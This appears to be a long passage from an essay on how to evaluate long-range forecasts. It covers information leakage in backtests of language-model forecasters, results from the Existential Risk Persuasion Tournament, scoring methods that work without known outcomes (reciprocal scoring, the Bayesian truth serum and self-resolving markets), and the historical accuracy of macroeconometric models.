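The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a researcher running a backtest in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question was settled by 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no". Conversely, if the researcher includes only settled questions, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be included early only if the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found problems of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another. Long deadlines make the problem worse because only one of the two answers can be final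 until the deadline passes. Researchers can avoid it by using a question only if they could have verified either answer by the test date.

Writing questions from old news reports creates other clues to the answers. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. On yes-or-no questions from that collection, even weak classifiers that used such clues were right more than 80% of the time.

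Search engines also leak later information, even when the tester restricts results to an earlier period. Some web pages carry the wrong date or have changed since publication. The ranking also reflects what became important later. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

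Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for leaks by changing the date in the question. Researchers often tell a model to ignore everything it knows after a certain day, and the test checks whether the model can follow that instruction. In one prompt, they told the model that today was 15 May 2005, gave it US growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, and told it not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. They then asked for the interest rate a year later. One model, Kimi-K2 Instruct, correctly answered 5%. It gave a plausible economic argument, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model inferred the rate or remembered it.

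To test whether the model is ignoring everything after 2002, Eliseev and Seleznev ask for many forecasts, then repeat the request with the same statistics but a current date long after the model's release. If it is, the two sets of forecasts should look alike. A difference suggests that the model is using its memory of what happened after 2005. In a second test, they move the 2002 limit up to the supposed current date to check whether background knowledge about 2005 affects the forecast. Such knowledge would make the model score better in the backtest than in real forecasting, because it won't have similar knowledge about periods after its training.

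None of the models passed either test, which is a good reason to distrust their backtest scores. But a different answer doesn't always prove a leak. A forecaster who knew nothing of events after 2002 might still be less certain about 2045 than about 2006, because the central bank would have had longer to change its methods. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that passing wouldn't prove a model was free of leaks either.

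A model can also match human forecasters in a backtest by copying their forecasts. People began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and a model could have read their odds. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the model the crowd's forecast and using that forecast as the baseline to measure how much the model improves on it.

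A backtest without leaks can still reward a lucky bet. Many political questions about 2025 depended on who won the American election in November 2024. A forecaster in September 2024 who treated one party's victory as certain might have had an even chance of doing very well on all of them, while one who allowed for both results would have done moderately well. Among many models tested, the top one may simply have bet on the right winner. Testing over several periods with different starting dates makes this luck easier to spot.

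The safest test uses only events after a model's release. Eliseev and Seleznev note that this leaves too little economic data to draw confident conclusions. Some researchers have instead trained language models only on text up to a chosen year, but these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their results may not apply to leading models. A safe test of a leading model can therefore cover only the time since its release, so a model released in 2026 can't be safely tested on 25-year forecasts until 2051.

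## Using near-term questions and other forecasters as substitutes

Scoring a long-range forecast before its outcome is known requires a substitute for the outcome, such as a related question that resolves soon or the judgment of other forecasters. Both provide quick feedback, but a good score on either is useful only if it is evidence of the long-range forecast's accuracy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

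From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

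By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| AI achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
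| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6/2.3, or 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may be little better as evidence than a single result, and the average ratio for one result is 2.8 to 1.

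The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast for that year was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

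Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields scored almost the same. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but not that it beat "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes the baselines' success to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

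### What a correlation near zero means

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither people who dismiss AI risk nor people who worry about it can claim support from the best short-range forecasters in this tournament.

A weak relationship could still exist. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Luck in people's scores also makes the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. The quarter is an assumption, but with only 38 questions, some of them related, luck could account for much of the variation.

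The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, so the tournament can't show whether the public, who are much less accurate, would have given worse forecasts for 2100. Similarly, a university that studies only its admitted students may find that entrance scores hardly predict grades, because it turned away everyone with a low score.

Short-range accuracy could matter even if its true correlation with the size of long-range estimates were zero. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 5%. The accurate forecasters all say 5%, while half the inaccurate ones say 0% and the other half say 10%. The correlation is zero, but only the accurate forecasters have the right estimate. To detect this pattern, researchers would need to check whether accurate forecasters' estimates lie closer together, and even that would show only that those forecasters agree.

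The short-range questions may also have been poor tests of the long-range disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence confirming their views when events won't soon prove them wrong. But someone who expects danger only from far more powerful systems would also give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The proponents also overestimated the long-range risk that other participants would forecast, which is harder to explain this way.

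### Choosing informative near-term questions

A near-term question is useful if its answer would change the long-range forecast. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend using clusters of early warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-range outcome but weakly with each other, so that forecasters don't count the same evidence twice.

One way to measure a near-term question's value is by the expected size of the change its answer would cause in a long-range forecast. The measure ignores direction because the expected rises and falls cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates this with two people who estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, each considering a different near-term question.

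| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast after "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast after "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |

For the concerned person, a "yes" would be reassuring, perhaps because it reports a success in safety research. It would lower the forecast by 18.8 percentage points, and a "no" would raise it by 4.7. The expected change is

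0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 percentage points.

The sceptic's expected change is only 0.9 percentage points, but the sceptic started at 1%. Another measure compares the near-term question with an oracle that reveals today whether the catastrophe will happen. Without the question's answer, the concerned person expects a log score of 0.562 on the catastrophe forecast. Knowing the answer would reduce the expected score to 0.533, and the oracle would reduce it to zero, so the question provides about 5% of the oracle's improvement. For the sceptic, it provides about 9%.

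The choice of score matters when probabilities are small. Under the Brier score, the concerned person's question is still worth about 5% as much as an oracle, but the sceptic's is worth only 1.4% as much.

A question can have little value even if one answer would change the forecast a lot, because that answer may be unlikely. Suppose an event would raise the sceptic's forecast from 1% to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected size of the change is 0.1 percentage points, about a tenth of the value of the sceptic's question in the table.

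### Questions that could settle a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. Suppose Gus and Hana disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a question about dangerous AI abilities will resolve in 2030.

| | Gus | Hana | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 40% | 10% | |
| Forecast after "yes" | 34% | 5.5% | 28.5 points |
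| Forecast after "no" | 19% | 0.5% | 18.5 points |

A "yes" would widen the gap, even though it would raise Hana's forecast more than fivefold. Gus, using his own 40%, expects an average gap of 22.5 points, and Hana, using her 10%, expects 19.5. Each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer.

If Gus and Hana gave the same probability of a "yes", the expected gap would stay at 24 points, unless an answer could reverse which of them was more worried. A question can therefore be expected to narrow the gap only if people disagree about its answer now. In the tournament, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the outcome will do little to show which group is the better forecaster. A better question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters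 gave this 1% and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for dividing questions through an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing questions. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median member of the concerned group worked 31.

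The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the fall had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that politicians and the public gave to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

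One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Each additional question might narrow the gap by less than that, because the answers may be related and the institute does not know how closely.

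Part of the reason is that the groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Evidence of faster AI progress would therefore leave much of their disagreement about this century unresolved. The participants also found that the near-term economic effects of AI, though a common topic in debates about AI risk, made weak dividing questions.

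The participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, referred some of the concerned ones. The groups therefore don't represent AI experts or forecasters in general. The long-range forecast also can't be fully checked in 2100, because its definition of catastrophe includes a human population below one million for at least a million years.

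### Scoring forecasters against each other

One of the most informative questions for both groups in the collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds. Forecasters can also be scored on how well they predict other people's judgments. A forecaster can predict what another group thinks about 2100 and learn the result the next day.

Simply paying people to agree doesn't work. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each privately receives a clue that is right 80% of the time. A forecaster whose clue points to "yes" should believe 80%. But the other person's clue has only a 68% chance of pointing the same way, so she should expect the other's honest forecast to average

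0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% = 61%.

If her pay falls with the squared distance between the two forecasts, she does best by reporting 61%. The other forecaster has the same reason to misreport, so she should then move lower still. This continues until both report 50% and ignore their clues.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) try to make agreement useful by choosing whom forecasters have to agree with. They divide people with strong track records into two teams that cannot communicate, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and award larger prizes for closer predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the method is attractive because, if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

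Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that at least one person will do the careful work, the others have to do it too in order to match.

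The mathematical argument assumes that each forecaster receives an unbiased clue about the truth. A forecaster who cares about both accuracy and the prize reports a weighted average of her best estimates of the truth and of the others' average. Her clue is her best estimate of both, so she reports it honestly. This works because forecasters in the model have no shared starting estimate, like the 50% above, that would make their reports differ from their clues. If every clue contained the same error, all the honest reports would contain it too.

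Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and a second, the reciprocal group, prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group, in units of the control group's standard deviation.

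The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61) on a second measure, which added up the squared distances between the outcome and five percentiles of each person's forecast. However, people could improve their expected score on this measure by putting all five percentiles at their best guess. The reciprocal group gave wider ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ranges on the other two, so it may have scored worse partly because it expressed more uncertainty. The experiment is good evidence that the method can motivate people over about four weeks, when everyone can look up recent figures.

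In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined forecast of total deaths was much too low. They expected 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The ranking of policies is harder to check. Later research supported the low rank for banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

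In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. One reason to do this is private information, since a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't find it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

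Larger teams don't help when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. A concerned expert who puts the risk at 20% and has to predict the sceptics' median would do best by answering 0.12%. Reciprocal scoring depends on forecasters not knowing the other team's bias in advance, but the superforecasters' views on AI risk are now public.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score higher for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than people predicted. If a share x of respondents give an answer and the geometric average of the predicted shares is y, the answer scores ln(x/y).

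Suppose a survey asks whether AI will raise economic growth above 10% a year by 2050. People who believe "yes" predict that 30% of respondents will agree with them, while people who believe "no" predict that only 17% will say "yes". If each person is confident in that prediction and knows what the other side predicts, they should expect these scores:

| Belief | Expected score for answering "yes" | Expected score for answering "no" |
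|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| "No" | −0.10 | 0.03 |

People do best by answering honestly, because they treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think and so expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. That is doubtful for AI risk, where the concerned participants gave more weight than the sceptics to multi-step theoretical arguments.

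Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the serum made answers to online surveys more honest, though honest answers can still be wrong. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the experimental evidence for mechanisms of this general kind as limited and mixed.

The serum can reward a correct minority. If most people in a survey think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the few who know it is Harrisburg may also know that most people get it wrong. They predict many wrong answers, so the correct answer turns out more common than the group predicted. This works only if some people know the truth, and perhaps nobody does on a question about 2100.

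### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that can pay participants without the outcome ever being known. Participants report probabilities one after another, and each can see all earlier reports. After each report, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser uses the last report in place of the outcome and pays earlier participants according to how much they moved the forecast towards that report. The last few participants receive a flat fee.

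If q is a person's forecast, p is the forecast just before it and r is the final one, the payment is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 30% to 50% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 60% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 20%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, even if everyone copies the first report.

Honest reporting can be the best strategy because the last person has seen much more evidence than the earlier ones. In the two-forecaster example, the forecaster who believed 80% did best by reporting 61% because the other had only one clue. Her best report would have been 78% if the other had had ten independent clues and reported honestly. In the market, later participants also see her report, which tempts her to exaggerate it to make the final forecast more certain. Enough independent evidence arriving after her report also removes this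 temptation. The last few people can't be paid by the same rule because too little evidence arrives after they report.

The result depends on strong assumptions, namely that participants are rational, share the same starting beliefs and have clues that are independent once the true outcome is fixed. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this but report no experiment, and they call for tests on real questions.

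*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on ordinary self-resolving markets, which pay out at their own final price. It compares them to a bubble, because the price need not be tied to anything outside the market. In one example it discusses, researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, then settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but this is no evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected to be paid based on the replications.

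### When everyone agrees on an error

All of these methods can reward a shared mistake. If the organisers had scored the olympiad question in 2022 by closeness to the superforecasters' 2.3%, someone who said 2.3% would have had a perfect score, and someone who said 60% would have had a squared error of 0.33. Once AI reached gold level in July 2025, their Brier scores would have been 0.95 and 0.16 respectively.

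Adding participants reduces this danger only if they bring separate evidence. If 100 people base their forecasts of transformative AI on the same model, the final price in a self-resolving market may contain little more information than the first. The truth serum would also give a mistaken answer a high score if it was more common than people predicted.

Karger and colleagues accept that agreement is an imperfect substitute and call these scores a "silver standard". They propose asking two questions about each event, one about the outcome and one about the other team's forecast of it. The second gives feedback within days, and once the outcome is known, researchers can check whether people who predicted their peers well also predicted the event well. The first results would come from short-range questions, though, so using them to judge forecasts for 2100 would mean assuming that short-range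 findings hold at long range, just as using short-range accuracy directly does.

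## How accurate large macroeconomic models were

Forecasters of economic growth rarely need a substitute for the outcome, because official figures arrive within months. Macroeconometric models, the systems of equations that represent a whole economy, therefore have a track record that goes back to the 1940s. A toy version needs only three equations:

C = 100 + 0.6Y

I = 20 + 0.1Y₋₁

Y = C + I + G

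Y is this year's output, Y₋₁ is last year's, C is household consumption, I is business investment and G is government spending, all in billions of dollars. In the first equation, households spend 60 cents of each extra dollar of income. In the second, firms invest more after a good year. The third is bookkeeping, since someone buys everything the economy produces. Economists estimate the numbers in the first two equations from past data and then solve all three together:

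Y = (120 + 0.1Y₋₁ + G) / 0.4.

If output was 1,000 last year and the government spends 180, the model forecasts 1,000 again. Another $1 of government spending raises the forecast by $2.50, because the dollar becomes someone's income and that person spends part of it. A government can't use a trend line to predict the effects of its own spending, which is one reason governments wanted these models. But the equations don't predict government spending, so the forecaster has to supply it. Economists call such inputs exogenous.

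### How the models grew

Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, published a model of the American economy in 1939. Lawrence Klein followed with a 16-equation model that covered investment, inventories, wages, rents, housing and the demand for money. The models of the 1960s were larger, and were quarterly instead of annual. One that Klein helped to build at the Wharton School in Philadelphia grew from about 30 estimated equations to about 50. *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models* (Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues, 1972) reports that in 1963 only the University of Michigan regularly issued forecasts from such a model. Within a decade, the Wharton School, the US Department of Commerce and several large companies also issued them regularly.

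The Federal Reserve Board, which runs America's central bank, built the FRB-MIT-Penn model with academics from MIT and the University of Pennsylvania between 1966 and 1970. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modeling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) describes their different aims. The Federal Reserve's staff wanted forecasts quickly and a way to trace how their decisions affected the economy. The academics, led by Franco Modigliani and Albert Ando, wanted to settle an argument with Milton Friedman about how strongly the money supply affects the economy. The two sides kept separate versions until 1969.

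Graduate students and staff each wrote a block of equations for housing, wages or bank lending. A block that fitted its own data could still produce nonsense when joined to the others, and the team considered it a major achievement when the model ran eight years ahead without its figures exploding. Arthur Burns, chairman of the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s, distrusted such models. Several former colleagues recalled that he had the middle of three policy options written to match the policy he preferred, whatever the independent forecasts showed.

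### Wrong inputs, wrong equations and the forecaster's hand

The public judges economists mostly by whether their forecasts come true. Zarnowitz (1992) points out in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting* that this standard doesn't distinguish a wrong model from a wrong assumption about outside events. Economists separate the two by running the model twice, once with the inputs the forecaster guessed beforehand (an ex ante forecast) and once with the inputs that occurred (an ex post forecast).

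Forecasters also change the equations by hand. If they expect a dock strike, they lower the constant in the equation for imports and raise it again for the recovery. They also adjust the constant when an equation's recent predictions have been too high, or when the statistical office revises its data. In the toy model, a forecaster who thinks households have become cautious might lower the constant in the consumption equation from 100 to 92.

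Say that the forecaster expected government spending of 200, it turned out to be 190, and output came in at 1,010. The model could then have given four different forecasts of output:

| | Guessed spending (ex ante) | Actual spending (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| Equations left alone | 1,050 | 1,025 |
| Constant lowered by 8 | 1,030 | 1,005 |

Without the adjustment, the ex ante forecast is 40 too high. The wrong guess about spending accounts for 25 of that, and the remaining 15 comes from the equations or from chance events that no equation could include. The adjustment lowers both forecasts by 20, which improves both here. If the forecaster had guessed spending of 192, the errors would have cancelled and the adjusted forecast would have been exactly right, at 1,010, although both the guess and the equations were wrong.

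An example from 1968 shows why the distinction matters. In late 1967, forecasters widely assumed that a 10% income tax surcharge would apply for all of 1968, but it began only in July. Evans and his co-authors argue that a forecast that was too low only because of this delay was better than one that got the right figure by assuming no surcharge.

Ex post forecasts favour models that explain less. In the extreme case, a model that sets output equal to a constant times some exogenous number forecasts perfectly once someone supplies that number. A fair comparison of models therefore has to consider which inputs each one receives. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Introduction and Summary*, still regard the ex post forecast, with the forecaster's own adjustments left in, as the true test of a model. One reason is that a government may change its policy in response to a forecast, which makes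 the guessed inputs wrong for reasons unrelated to the equations.

### Klein's model after the war

*A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* (Christ, 1951) reports and extends one of the earliest tests, Andrew Marshall's test of Klein's model. Klein had fitted his equations to data from the years between the wars. Marshall put the actual figures for 1946 and 1947 into them and checked whether the errors were larger than expected from the earlier data. He set the limit wide enough that an equation that still held would almost never fail. Of the twelve equations he tested, seven passed, two failed in one of the years, and three were hopeless.

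One of the three was the equation for consumption, whose predictions were about 15% too low in both years. Christ suggests this was because Americans had come out of the war with about twice as much money, after inflation, as they had held at any time from 1921 to 1939. Their holdings had followed a smooth trend between the wars, so Klein couldn't have detected any effect on spending from his data, and his equation could fit those years without including it.

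Marshall also compared the equations with two baselines, "same as last year" and "same change as last year". The three worst equations failed this test, which Christ thought too lenient because it rejected an equation only when its errors were about three times the baseline's.

Christ then replaced the equations that had done badly, fitted the model again with the two post-war years included, and tested it on 1948. According to a later study, he concluded that the model showed signs of structural change, meaning that its equations no longer described the economy as they had before, and that it was generally no better than mechanical rules. One year is weak evidence, since a surprise in 1948 would have affected output, jobs and prices together. Repeating the exercise with better models and more data made the conclusion more convincing.

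### Seven models against a mechanical rule

In *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, Cooper (1972) collected seven models that economists had fitted to different periods and different versions of the statistics. He re-estimated them all on the same data, from 1949 to 1960, and then used them to forecast each of the next 20 quarters, one quarter at a time.

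Cooper compared the large models with autoregressions, equations that use no economic theory and forecast a series only from its own recent values. Each autoregression used up to eight quarters of past values, and Cooper chose the number that fitted best. "No change" and "same change" are special cases of an autoregression, so this is a harder baseline to beat than either.

A table in Cooper's paper names the most accurate method for each of 33 variables or groups of variables. Counting the winners gives this:

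| Most accurate method | 1949–60 (data used for fitting) | Next 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 22 | 18 |
| Fromm model | 3 | 7 |
| Wharton model | 1 | 4 |
| Commerce Department (OBE) model | 0 | 2 |
| Liu model | 6 | 1 |
| Klein model | 1 | 1 |
| Friend-Taubman and Goldfeld models | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's text, the autoregression had two more wins on the new data, for company profits and retained earnings, which would bring its total to 20.

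These results are worse for the models than they look. To win a row, the autoregression had to beat the best of all the models that forecast the variable, and nobody in 1960 could have known which one that would be. The Liu model seemed the strongest on the data used for fitting, but then won only one row. The models also received the true values of their exogenous inputs, which no forecaster has when making a forecast. In the models' favour, the Fromm model was the most accurate in both periods on real output, the figure people care about most, and economic models also won in both periods on inventory investment. The autoregressions won nearly all the rows for interest rates, prices and wages.

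Cooper also tested whether each equation had changed. He added up its squared errors over the 20 new quarters and divided the total by its average squared error in the original period. An equation that still fit as well as before should score about 20, and he treated anything above 31.4 as evidence of change. Most equations for spending, employment, taxes and finance exceeded that limit, including 16 of the 19 for financial quantities such as bank deposits. The worst, an equation for currency, scored 29,530, which means its typical error was about 38 times as large as in the original period.

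Some of these failures may reflect overfitting rather than a change in the economy. A modeller who tries many equations and keeps the best will get small errors on the original data by luck alone, and the errors will grow on new data even if the economy hasn't changed. Cooper cites Friedman's remark that a good fit reflects the persistence of the investigator as well as the quality of the model. Either way, a user can't rely on the model's past errors. Stability also didn't guarantee accuracy. Most of the price equations passed the stability test, but the autoregressions still forecast most prices better.

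### Was the race fair?

Stephen Goldfeld, who had built one of the losing models, objected in a comment printed with the paper that Cooper had altered several models to make them comparable, leaving them in forms their owners would not have used. One model described changes over half-years, and Cooper turned it into a quarterly model of levels with a trend added. Cooper also estimated Goldfeld's spending equations in current dollars, although the originals allowed for inflation.

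Goldfeld's more important objection was that Cooper had tested only forecasts one quarter ahead. Consecutive quarters resemble each other, which suits an autoregression, and people who set budgets need to look further. He gave these average errors in forecasts of real output from 1955 to 1966, in billions of dollars:

| Quarters ahead | Autoregression | Commerce Department model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.35 |
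| 2 | 6.93 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 11.39 | 4.92 |
| 6 | 14.43 | 5.82 |

In these figures, the model's advantage grows the further ahead it forecasts, but its builders described it only in 1966, so the comparison shows how well it reproduced years they had already seen. Forecasts published in advance showed the opposite pattern. In *Forecasting Economic Conditions*, Zarnowitz (1972) found that business economists beat simple extrapolation one to three quarters ahead, but generally did not from four quarters on. Most of them didn't use large models, so this doesn't refute Goldfeld, but it suggests how much of the long-range advantage in his table might disappear when forecasters have to guess the inputs and predict years they haven't seen.

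The FRB-MIT-Penn model went through a similar dispute. Goldfeld cited its results for 1958 to 1968 as evidence that a carefully built model could be more accurate than its rivals even one quarter ahead, but its builders already had data for most of those years when they fitted it. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, compared it with time-series equations, which forecast each variable from its own past values and past errors. The large model was more accurate over the period used for fitting, but the simple equations were generally more accurate in later quarters. The two results are compatible, but the later quarters matter more when choosing a forecaster.

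### What judgment added

Evans and his co-authors also objected to tests like Cooper's because nearly every econometric forecast involves some judgment. They thought that anyone testing a model that had never been adjusted was attacking a straw man. They wanted to examine models with surviving records of the actual forecasts, guessed inputs and adjustments, and found only two, the Wharton and Commerce Department models.

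They found that the forecasts economists actually issued, with guessed inputs and hand-made adjustments, were often more accurate than the unadjusted equations run on the true inputs. In those cases, the adjustments more than made up for errors in the guessed inputs. Evans had learned the value of adjustments himself. He made none to the first forecasts from his own model, in early 1963, and later put this down to naivety.

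Some equations forecast very poorly without adjustments. Haitovsky and colleagues ran the Wharton model in several ways, including one supposedly with no adjustments. But even in that run they kept a mechanical version of the correction to the labour force equation because, according to a footnote, the unemployment forecast was often wrong by several percentage points without a correction.

Some of this improvement requires no insight. One routine method subtracts the average of an equation's last two errors from its next forecast. If the toy model's consumption equation had been 6 and then 10 too high, the rule would lower the constant by 8, which is the adjustment in the earlier example. Goldfeld reported that allowing for recent errors cut the Commerce Department model's error one quarter ahead by about 25%. Comparing the forecaster's adjustments with this rule shows what judgment adds.

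If much of the accuracy comes from adjustments, a good record doesn't show that the equations are right. Karl Brunner, an economist who sided with Friedman on money, made this objection in 1973. He argued that the models needed so much "pragmatic numerology" to fit the data that their forecasts supported neither the theories behind them nor the policy advice based on them. A government that asks what a tax cut will do is relying on the equations, and perhaps also on the forecaster's feel for the next two quarters, but only the forecaster's feel has a good record.

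### The case for the models

The published forecasts were better than the tests of bare equations suggest. Gerard Adams and Michael Evans compared five years of Wharton forecasts with those of leading business economists and found the model's forecasts more accurate. Evans had built the model, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the forecasts were made beforehand. Zarnowitz examined a much longer record in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?* and found that professional forecasts were generally more accurate than simple baselines, including autoregressions. Annual forecasts of real growth missed by 1.2 percentage points on average. He also found that no single method was consistently best and that most forecasters used a mixture.

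The people who built these models also had purposes other than forecasting. Ando told the committee overseeing the FRB-MIT-Penn project that he wasn't optimistic about its short-run forecasts. He and Modigliani wanted to learn how monetary policy affects housing, investment and consumption, and their work on the model led to new theories of credit and interest rates. When companies later began selling forecasts from such models, clients paid for the adjustments that critics complained about.

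But this defence makes the standard harder to meet. A forecaster of next year's output can rely on historical regularities, while a policy model must estimate what happens when the government departs from them. Haitovsky and his co-authors say that a policy model should therefore pass stricter tests, and if its ex post forecasts are inaccurate, its estimate of the effect of a dollar of spending may also be wrong. Robert Lucas went further in the 1970s and argued that the equations would change whenever policy did.

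### Recessions

An average error of 1.2 points is tolerable in an ordinary year, but people need forecasts most when the economy is about to turn, and forecasts have a poor record at those times. Inflation-adjusted American output fell in 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974. Zarnowitz was able to study ten forecasts for those years, and eight of them predicted a rise.

Forecasters' apparent successes often came from noticing a recession that had already begun. Late in 1953, for example, they correctly predicted that 1954 would be worse, but the economy had already peaked in about July 1953. Forecasts made around the middle of a year for the following year identified turning points not much better than guesswork did.

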